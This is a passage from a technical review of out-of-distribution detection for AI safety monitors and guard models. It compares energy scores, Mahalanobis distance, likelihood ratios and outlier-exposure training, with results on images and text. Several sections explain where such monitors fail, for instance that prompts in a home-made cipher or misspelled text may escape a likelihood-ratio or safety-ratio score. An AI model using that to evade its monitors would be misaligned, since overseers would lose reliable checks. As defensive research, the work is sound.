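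Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) object to the theory behind the margin loss in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Once a classifier is trained, the normalizing constant Z is the same for every input, so ignoring it doesn't change which inputs look least probable. But Z changes during training, so lowering an input's energy may not make it more probable under the model. Their alternative loss uses the difference between two examples' energies, in which Z cancels out.

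They compared the two losses using altered copies of familiar images, such as rotated or blurred ones, in place of outliers. Changing the loss barely affected the average FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted) on CIFAR-10, which went from 15.6% to 15.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it fell from 49.8% to 39.3%. So the objection may matter in practice, although a detector needs only a gap between the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images, whether or not those energies correspond to a proper density.

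Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, applied the margin loss to a guard model built on GPT-2, a small language model. The familiar data were about 19,000 short prompts in ordinary language, both safe and unsafe, and the outliers were 17,176 jailbreak prompts. The group tested whether the model recognised ten kinds of jailbreak as unfamiliar. On this model, the energy score balanced misses and false alarms less well than Mahalanobis distance, even though the training had targeted the energy. Because the training outliers were also jailbreaks, the test was easier than one with an entirely new kind of input. All the unfamiliar test prompts were harmful, so the results don't show how the detector would treat harmless text in an unfamiliar style.

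### Distance from the training data

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average of the training activations, relative to how much those activations vary in that direction. If h is the input's list of activations, μ the training average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, the distance is

d(x) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

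Suppose there are only two activations. In the training data, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Inputs at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the centre. But the training data have a variance of 1.8 in the direction where both activations rise, and only 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Dividing the squared Euclidean distance, 8, by each variance gives squared Mahalanobis distances of 4.4 and 40, so the distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second input is farther away because its combination of activations is very unusual, even though neither activation is unusual alone.

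For a monitor, the usual version of the distance score computes one centre for harmful training examples and another for harmless ones, with a shared covariance matrix, and measures an input's distance to the nearer centre. The detector flags the input if this distance is above, for example, the 99th percentile of the training distances. Because the score doesn't use logits, constant shifts in the logits don't affect it, and it works for a probe with a single output.

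### Results on images and text

In 2020 the energy score looked like a clear improvement. Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers on six collections of unfamiliar images and reported these average FPR95 figures:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Energy after training with the margin loss | 3.3% | 47.6% |

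The margin loss hardly changed the classifiers' accuracy on familiar images. Without the margin loss, the energy score still failed to flag a third of the unfamiliar images on the easier task and nearly three quarters on the harder one.

Later tests weakened the case for the basic energy score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under standard conditions and found that none was consistently best. The table shows AUROC for the three scores that need no extra training, on CIFAR and on ImageNet's thousand categories. "Near" images are harder to tell from the familiar ones.

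| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Largest probability | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.554 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.743 |

On near images, energy and the largest probability were practically tied, while Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than chance on ImageNet.

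Energy could even do worse than the largest probability at a strict threshold. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 48.2% for energy and 37.2% for the largest probability, although the two had almost the same AUROC. Part of the reversal came from the largest probability doing better in Wu's tests than in Liu's. On house numbers, energy accepted about 35% of the images in both, while the largest probability accepted 48% in Liu's tests but only 26% in Wu's, which used a different network. The size of energy's original advantage therefore seems to have depended on the classifier.

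On text, energy did little better than the largest probability. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters. When the unfamiliar text differed mainly in style or source, FPR95 was 89% for both scores. When it belonged to new categories, such as an unknown kind of request to a chatbot, FPR95 was 54% for energy and 57% for the largest probability.

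### Why distances miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues divide the errors of Mahalanobis distance into two main kinds. In the first, the network's features, meaning the activations just before its output layer, don't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dog features overlapped almost entirely with the cat features, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537.

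To estimate this error in larger networks, the group trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat its error on new images as unavoidable for any feature-based detector, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear classifier misses. But the classifier was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the error was over 5% on one difficult collection.

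The second kind of error comes from irrelevant features, which can obscure a useful one. Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in a single feature, by five standard deviations on average. This adds 25 to their average squared distance. With two independent, normally distributed features, familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 2, with a standard deviation of 2, so the extra 25 is easy to detect and the AUROC is 0.999. With 1,000 such features, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 45, so the extra 25 is only about half a standard deviation and the AUROC drops to about 0.65.

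To measure this effect, Li's group reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, using both familiar and unfamiliar images to choose them. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The method can't be used in a real detector, because it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. In one network, the combinations that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. Variants of the distance can estimate which features are irrelevant from familiar data alone, but they brought little or no gain on some networks.

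Scaling by the covariance can make detection worse. For one ImageNet classifier, researchers gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. The new distances described the familiar images less accurately, but they detected unfamiliar ones better at every step. The differences that helped detection may have been in directions where familiar images already varied a lot, which Mahalanobis distance gives less weight.

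### What training can erase

A guard model doesn't have to distinguish formal from casual English if the style has no bearing on harm. Training could therefore remove that distinction from its activations, and a distance score would no longer detect an unfamiliar style. For this to happen, the difference between styles has to disappear or become small compared with the variation among familiar inputs. Shrinking a feature by the same factor for every input wouldn't have this effect, because its spread would shrink too and the Mahalanobis distance would stay the same.

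Chen and colleagues found evidence that ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. They used RoBERTa's activations to compute Mahalanobis distances before and after training it to classify text. To test changes of style or source, they used two collections of film reviews and two of comments labelled for toxicity. Labelling toxicity is similar to a monitor's task. Fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 on these changes from 29.9% to 81.0%, but on new categories it lowered FPR95 from 70.7% to 33.9%.

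The group then checked what information the activations still contained as training went on. The two collections of film reviews averaged 19 and 230 tokens per review, so length alone could tell them apart. As the network learned to classify the short reviews, its activations contained less and less information about sentence length and word order, and the distance score became worse at detecting the long reviews. Training methods designed to preserve the original features helped, but the best of them still had an FPR95 of 60.3% for changes of style or source.

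Hard negatives may strengthen this effect, but that is an inference, since Chen's group didn't test them. The inference is most plausible for matched negatives, which reward a guard model for ignoring style. Hard negatives could also improve a distance score. Telling close cases apart might require finer features of the content, and some of these might separate new kinds of request from familiar ones, much as fine-tuning helped with new categories.

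Developers can limit the damage from fine-tuning by keeping the original network. Chen's group combined the distances from the original and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, which lowered the average FPR95 by about 8 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. A guard model using this approach would need to run a second network on every input. Activation probes avoid the damage because training them leaves the activations unchanged.

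## How do likelihood ratios measure unfamiliarity?

Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance from a single centre amounts to fitting a bell curve to the familiar activations and ranking inputs by how improbable they are under it. A developer could also fit a more flexible model to the activations or to the text itself. An input's likelihood is the probability the model assigns to it or, for continuous data, the probability density, meaning probability per unit of space.

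### Why low probability is not enough

An improbable input isn't necessarily from somewhere else. Li and colleagues give an example with two bell curves. Familiar inputs come from N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones from N(2,1), with mean 2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log [ p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar) ] = x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2.

| x | Density under familiar data | Log ratio |
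|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | −8 |
| 0 | 0.399 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 4 |

The inputs −3 and 3 are equally improbable under the familiar distribution, so a detector that uses only familiar density gives them the same score. But −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one, while 3 is 55 times more probable under the unfamiliar one. Flagging low familiar densities gives an AUROC of 0.86, and flagging high ratios of unfamiliar to familiar density gives 0.92. With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs, the density detector misses 48% of unfamiliar inputs and the ratio detector misses 36%.

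Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that density does far worse when the unfamiliar inputs lie inside the familiar data. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs also have mean 0, but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Nearly all of them lie close to 0, where the familiar density is highest. A detector that flags low densities then has an AUROC of about 0.06, which means it ranks the two groups almost entirely in the wrong order.

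Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a mild version of this in the kind of data a monitor might read. He summarised how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, and measured each tweet's distance from a set of harmless tweets. Hateful tweets should have been farther away, but the AUROC was 0.444, which is below chance. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain some relevant information. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre, but they were so tightly clustered that many were closer than harmless ones. The same score ranked spam correctly, with an AUROC of 0.742.

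Intuitions about density are also unreliable when inputs have many dimensions. If each of 1,000 numbers comes from N(0,1), the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet practically every sample lies about 32 units from that point. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of probable. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one measures. For example, the all-zero point's distance from the centre is very atypical, but the average of its 1,000 numbers is typical.

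### The best test needs a second distribution

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that the best test for choosing between two known distributions flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer of the inputs it should flag. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Unlike density, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the data. Switching to a logarithmic scale can change which inputs have low density, but it multiplies an input's two densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

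A developer who knows how common unfamiliar inputs are can also use the ratio to calculate the probability that an input is unfamiliar. In the first example, suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. An input of 3 has a ratio of 55, but the probability that it is unfamiliar is only 36%, because familiar inputs are much more common.

But nobody knows the unfamiliar distribution in advance, and a wrong guess can make a detector worse than chance. Suppose a detector uses the log-likelihood ratio 2x − 2, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs come from N(2,1). If they actually come from N(−2,1), its AUROC is 0.08.

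Zhang and Wischik argue that every detector of this kind relies on some stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution, whether or not its designers say so. Flagging low-density inputs, for example, amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. They also derive the stand-in implied by flagging inputs whose label is uncertain, though they don't know what data from it would look like. In their view, the likelihood ratio is the principled method, and flagging low density is a special case of it with a bad assumption. That seems right, but it still leaves the difficulty of choosing a stand-in.

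### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a stand-in that needs no unfamiliar data. They assumed an input has a background part, such as the sky in a photograph or the common words in a text, and a meaningful part specific to the familiar data. If the two parts are independent, the input's likelihood is the product of their likelihoods, and the background can dominate it.

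The method uses two models with the same design. The first trains on familiar data. The second trains on copies in which, typically, 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters have been replaced at random. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns but leaves broad statistics largely intact. The score is

log p(x | first model) − log p(x | second model).

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out of the ratio. A low score means the first model predicts the input little better than the second, which counts as a sign of unfamiliarity.

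The group tested the ratio on a well-known failure, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 tends to give photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.095, and the ratio raised it to 0.931. In a similar test, with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. Likelihood in that second test had mostly tracked how much of each picture was black (a correlation of 0.85).

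Their genomics experiment was closer to a practical problem. The familiar data were short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar sequences came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. The likelihood ratio reached 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers and 0.525 for Mahalanobis distance. That was the best result at the time, but when one familiar sequence was paired with one unfamiliar sequence, the ratio still ranked the familiar one as more unfamiliar about a quarter of the time.

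The method depends on the right amount of corruption, which the group chose using other unfamiliar data, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images. Choi, Yoon and colleagues later reported in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods trained on perturbed images fail on some unfamiliar datasets.

A developer could instead train one classifier to separate familiar inputs from corrupted ones, since a classifier's odds approximate the same ratio. Ren's group also tried this and got an AUROC of 0.455 on the digits, compared with 0.994 for the two models, and 0.635 on the bacteria. They suggest that features that help detect corrupted inputs may not help detect other unfamiliar inputs. A digit resembles neither clothing nor corrupted clothing, so training doesn't determine the classifier's output for it.

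Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, encountered the same weakness when detecting unknown objects on roads. They pasted objects from other photographs into street scenes and trained a classifier to pick out the pasted pixels. An ordinary classifier was overconfident where it had little training data. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, e₁ for "unfamiliar" and e₀ for "familiar", and the probability of "unfamiliar" is (e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + e₁ + 2). This probability is 0.5 when there is no evidence for either answer. Their method's average false-positive rate over five benchmarks was 2.5%, the lowest among the methods they compared.

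### Better models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the failures of likelihood may persist even as models of the familiar data improve. In their first example, the best model of the familiar data is N(0,1), and flagging inputs to which it assigns low density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, N(−10,1), reaches 0.92. Its density falls steadily from left to right over almost all the data, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the true likelihood ratio.

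The wrong model scores higher only because its error happens to be in the direction away from the unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, it would score 0.08. So the example shows that a good fit to familiar data doesn't guarantee good detection, but not that developers should prefer bad models.

The group found the same conflict in trained models as when they changed the covariance in Mahalanobis distance. They trained models of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The models with the poorest fit detected them badly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed completely on photographs of textures. It could often restore a texture image accurately after the researchers added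 noise, although it had never trained on such images.

One problem is that likelihood reflects details unrelated to familiarity. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds accurately will make every dog look more unfamiliar than every cat, which doesn't help to detect unfamiliar images such as aeroplanes. A model that captured only "dog" and "cat" would avoid this, but choosing the right level of detail requires some idea of what the detector should catch.

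Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, reports that one common family of models still often gives unfamiliar images unexpectedly high likelihoods. His remedy distorts each image before scoring it, with more distortion for images that are less similar to a stored set of familiar examples. The remedy worked even when the model received only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored examples accounts for much of the detection. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that likelihood ratios and similar corrections still reduce a model's response to one or a few numbers. It proposes keeping the responses from all parts of the model and judging inputs in batches.

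### Ratios between language models

Likelihoods are easy to compute for text because a language model gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text. Every extra token lowers the product, so long texts have low likelihoods even when they are easy to predict. Perplexity corrects for length by raising e to the average of −log p per token. For example, a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 at any length. Perplexity can still be high for a familiar text full of unusual names and low for an unfamiliar text made of stock phrases.

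Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a ratio instead. The score is a text's likelihood under a general language model divided by its likelihood under a copy of that model fine-tuned on the familiar data. The general model stands in for a model of unfamiliar text, on the assumption that such text is at least ordinary human language.

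Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on contracts. A long clause might have a log-likelihood of −60 under the general model and −45 under the fine-tuned one, so the log ratio is −15 and the clause looks familiar. A short joke might have log-likelihoods of −30 and −33, so the log ratio is 3 and the joke looks unfamiliar. Likelihood alone, under either model, would rank the clause as less familiar than the joke.

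The group tested this mainly with Llama 2. These are AUROCs for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests in a chatbot's 150 categories | Requests outside them | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
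| Ordinary email (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 arose because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. Length might also have helped the ratio, since a long post contains more tokens on which the fine-tuned model can do better than the general one. In Saghir's experiments, one detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length. The newsgroup tests are also easy. An earlier method, which measured distances in the activations of a small pretrained model, scored 1.000 on the same review sentences.

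The chatbot test is harder because the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones. The ratio beat the other methods that don't use category labels on this test, but a Mahalanobis method that uses them scored 0.982.

Likelihood alone beat the ratio on text messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because spammers misspell words to get past filters. Both the general model and the fine-tuned one give such text a low probability, so the ratio may not rise. A monitor could have the same problem with attacks written in odd characters or a home-made code. When the group had examples of spam, they fine-tuned the general model on them, and the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000, but spam was then no longer unfamiliar to the detector.

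The ratio also did poorly on short questions. With a model specialised in law, it had an AUROC of only 0.25 on general-knowledge questions, well below chance. The group then had the specialised model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer alone, which raised the AUROC to 0.91. With a model specialised in mathematics, the same change raised it from 0.21 to only 0.64. Still, scoring the answer was the only approach that stayed above chance in every comparison they report.

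*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) also applies a ratio to answers, to keep a chatbot on its permitted subject. A general model generates an answer, and a second model, trained only on text about that subject, scores it. The system accepts the answer if the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it, averaged over its length, is below a limit. Otherwise, the general model tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The second model never receives the user's prompt, so a malicious prompt can't manipulate it directly, but its score also can't reflect whether the prompt makes an unusual answer reasonable.

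A developer can't get this ratio directly from an existing guard model. Most guard models are trained to predict only the verdict, so nothing in their training teaches them to assign higher probability to the training texts. The developer would have to fine-tune another copy on the texts themselves.

### A guard model that scores the text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that Lek and colleagues built, does learn to predict the text. It is built on LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. To judge a user's request, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its tokens and predicts them twice, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe". The score is

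s(x) = log p(x|unsafe) − log p(x|safe),

and a positive score means a verdict of "unsafe". To judge a reply, the model does the same with the reply's tokens while the request stays visible.

The model estimates each likelihood from a sample of tokens. Suppose it hides 15 tokens of a 100-token request, and their log-probabilities add up to −30.0 under "unsafe" and −30.3 under "safe". Scaling up to all 100 tokens gives −200 and −202, so the score is 2. If the two labels are equally common, the probability of "unsafe" is σ(2) = 0.88. In practice, the model averages over three random samples for each label, which takes more compute than an ordinary guard model's single prediction.

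LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error of the guard models compared, averaging 0.088 over seven benchmarks, followed by Llama Guard 3 (0.095) and WildGuard (0.109). It also had the lowest average on two other measures of how accurate its probabilities were. But on OpenAI's moderation data, its calibration error was 0.160, higher than Llama Guard 3's 0.071.

It is unclear how much the ratio contributes to the better probabilities. In the group's comparison, the ratio scored an average of 4 F1 points higher than a direct verdict from the same network. But that comparison favours the ratio, because the network was trained for it, and calibration wasn't tested. The better probabilities might also come from the choice of base model or training data.

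Scoring the whole text seems to reduce some shortcuts. When the researchers replaced a safe request with an unsafe one but kept the same safe reply, LLaDA-Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on the reply rose by 6 percentage points, while Qwen3Guard's rose by 42. LLaDA-Guard also correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, more than Qwen3Guard (80%) but fewer than Llama Guard 3 (95%).

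### Why a safety ratio does not measure familiarity

LLaDA-Guard's ratio compares how well a request fits two kinds of familiar text, the safe and the unsafe training examples. A request in a home-made cipher might have log-likelihoods of −900 under "unsafe" and −902 under "safe". Its score would be 2, the same as for the ordinary request with −200 and −202. The cipher request is far less probable under both labels, but subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes that information. Good calibration on the benchmarks doesn't fix this, and Lek and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee under every change in the data.

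The training loss has two parts. The first separates the two labels, and it can be small even if both likelihoods are very low, as long as the text is more likely under the correct label. The second addresses this by rewarding a high likelihood under the correct label. As a result, the model learns something about how probable a text is overall, but its verdict doesn't depend on this.

A familiarity score could use the average of p(x|unsafe) and p(x|safe), which estimates how probable the text is under the training data as a whole if the labels are equally common. Dividing the original LLaDA's likelihood for the same text by that average would give a ratio like the one Zhang and colleagues use. Lek's group did not test this, so we don't know whether it would work.

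Hard negatives would affect the two ratios differently. They raise p(x|safe) for harmless look-alikes, which lowers their harm score as intended. The unfamiliarity ratio doesn't depend on the label. If one kind of question grows from 0.01% to 1% of the training texts, an accurate model assigns it 100 times the probability, and its unfamiliarity ratio falls by the same factor. As with energy and distance scores, similar new attacks would probably look more familiar too. To make a detector flag such inputs, a developer would have to put them in the data that represents unfamiliar text on the other side of the ratio.

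## Do outliers close to the boundary make better training data for detectors?

Near-boundary outliers lie close to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas harmless look-alikes lie close to the boundary between harmful and harmless ones. For example, an innocent question about ransomware can be very close to the harm boundary and still be as familiar as anything in a monitor's training data.

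### The outlier-exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on outliers because images and text unrelated to a classifier's task are cheap and plentiful. For a classifier with K labels, the loss is

L = average over familiar examples of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, with y as the correct label. The second term treats every label as equally correct for an outlier, so it is smallest when the classifier gives each label the same probability, 1/K. The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. For a monitor with two labels, an outlier scored 0.99 contributes a loss of 2.31 to the second term's average, and one scored 0.5 contributes 0.69, the minimum. After training, a low top probability counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

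*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a more general formula in which the outlier term can take other forms. The energy margin loss and ATOM's extra "unfamiliar" class both fit this formula. Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure significantly improved detection on images and text, including on kinds of input that were not among the training outliers.

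### How ATOM and POEM choose outliers

For each round of training, ATOM, the method from Chen and colleagues, samples 400,000 outliers from its pool and ranks them by the current model's unfamiliarity score. It skips the lowest-scoring images (50,000 when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, 200,000 when CIFAR-100 is) and selects the next 100,000. The pool contains near-copies of familiar images, and labelling those "unfamiliar" would train the model to reject images it should accept. ATOM also makes tiny changes to the pixels of half the outliers in each batch to lower their unfamiliarity scores.

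*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) scores outliers by how close they are to the boundary. The model computes f(x), a weighted sum of an image's features, and estimates the probability that the image is an outlier as σ(f(x)). The boundary score is −|f(x)|, which is highest when that probability is 0.5. An outlier with f = 0.2 has a probability of 0.55 and a score of −0.2, while one with f = 3 has a probability of 0.95 and a score of −3. An image with f = −3 also scores −3, with a probability of only 0.05. Because POEM favours high scores, it tends to leave out familiar images mislabelled as outliers, but also the real outliers that the detector most confidently misclassifies as familiar.

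The weights of f are only estimates, and always using the best estimate could keep selecting the same sort of outlier. POEM instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and draws one set from it before each round, a technique called Thompson sampling. While the weights are uncertain, the draws vary, so the selected outliers vary too. The classifier then trains on 50,000 of them with the energy margin loss.

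### Why close outliers should be more informative

Suppose each input is a single number, all familiar inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the only outlier is at 100. Any cut-off between 1 and 100 separates them. A detector that puts it halfway, at 50.5, accepts an unfamiliar input at 10. If the outlier is at 2 instead, the halfway cut-off is 1.5 and the detector flags the input at 10. But training on either outlier doesn't add a lower cut-off, so the detector still accepts an input at −10.

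Chen and colleagues prove a version of this in many dimensions. In their model, familiar inputs follow a bell curve in d dimensions, and the detector accepts everything within some distance of an estimated centre. Estimating the centre accurately enough from familiar data alone takes on the order of d/γ² examples, where γ reflects the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Adding outliers just outside the familiar data reduces this to about d/γ⁴. If d is 10,000 and γ is 3.2, the number drops from roughly 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants. Distant outliers don't help, because the detector rejects them even when its estimate of the centre is poor. The method therefore discards outliers that are too far from a first estimate of the centre, and those so close that they are probably familiar data.

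The analysis in *POEM* models familiar inputs and outliers as two bell curves with a flat boundary between them. Ming and colleagues show that an upper limit on the detector's error falls as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary on average, though the actual error doesn't necessarily fall with it.

Both proofs assume that the training outliers cover the unfamiliar inputs the detector will face. In the ATOM proof, the near outliers surround the familiar data on every side, so the problem of the missing lower cut-off does not arise. In the POEM proof, the unfamiliar test inputs come from the same bell curve as the training outliers.

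### Early results in favour of close outliers

Chen and colleagues compared training on random outliers with training on selected ones, using the same loss for both. Selection lowered FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

The closest outliers weren't always the best. On CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 44.4% of unfamiliar images when ATOM skipped none of the lowest-scoring outliers, 26.9% when it skipped the first eighth, and 38.6% when it skipped the first three quarters. When the familiar images were house numbers, which hardly overlap with the outlier pool, skipping none worked best. The choice of pool mattered about as much as the selection from it. Replacing the pool with small versions of ImageNet photographs cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted on CIFAR-100 from 32.3% to 15.5%.

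Training on close outliers alone gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained this way accepted 1.9% of ordinary unfamiliar images, but 99.9% after an attacker made small changes to their pixels. ATOM, which also makes such pixel changes to the close outliers during training, accepted 20.6% of the attacked images. A detector trained on random outliers with the same pixel changes accepted 44.3%, so choosing close outliers did help once the training included attacks.

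On CIFAR-100, POEM reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 19.3% with random outliers to 15.1%. Tripling the number of random outliers left it at 19.2%, so choosing better outliers helped more than adding more. But most of the benefit came from having outliers at all. Without any in training, a detector based on the classifier's energy score accepted 65.9% of the unfamiliar images.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues compared near and far outliers more directly in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with one of three outlier sets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, or images from a generator trained to imitate the look of CIFAR-100 without showing any of its categories. The generated images contain patches of familiar objects in an unrecognisable arrangement. The table shows the AUROC for detecting images from Tiny-ImageNet,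 which none of the networks had trained on.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| Generated near images | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The near images did best on both networks, though house numbers and CIFAR-10 were practically tied on the second. House numbers are also less varied than the other sets and look less like Tiny-ImageNet, so distance from CIFAR-100 isn't the only possible explanation. A second test gives stronger evidence that closeness helps. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, ResNet-50 reached 0.870 after training on the generated images and 0.830 after training on CIFAR-10, even though the generated images were made to look like CIFAR-100, not house numbers.

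### Outliers missing from the pool

A selection method can only choose from the outliers it has. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the resulting problem in the form of a bound. With high probability, and under certain assumptions,

detection risk ≤ lowest risk achievable with the training outliers + αL · W(real, training) + terms that shrink with more data.

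Detection risk combines the average loss on familiar inputs with the loss, weighted by α, on the unfamiliar inputs the detector actually receives. W is the Wasserstein distance between those unfamiliar inputs and the training outliers, which is the smallest average distance the examples in one set must move to match the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as an input changes. Collecting more outliers from the same source shrinks the last terms but does not change W. Because the bound is only an upper limit on risk, a large W weakens the guarantee but doesn't mean the detector will fail.

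One response is to make new outliers. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, argue that developers can hardly know in advance which examples lie on the boundary, so the outliers they collect may not cover all of it. Their method, DivOE, takes some of the outliers in each batch and alters their pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the outlier loss, up to a limit. The current model is more likely to accept the resulting images. The classifier then trains on them and the rest of the batch.

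DivOE lowered FPR95 relative to ordinary outlier exposure, from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Altering every outlier could make detection worse, which suggests that the variety of the original outliers matters too. The altered outliers add variety and are also closer to the boundary, so the results don't show how much each property contributes.

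Zhu and colleagues also reran POEM and the version of ATOM without pixel changes. Both did worse than ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (about 17.8% against 13.8%) and on ImageNet. The methods also use different losses, so selecting close outliers may not be the cause. The next table compares random and selected outliers under the same loss.

| Test | Familiar images | Random outliers | Selected outliers |
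|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| ATOM, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| POEM, Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| POEM, Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| POEM, rerun by Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| POEM, rerun by Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| POEM, rerun by Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet | 66.9% | 67.8% |

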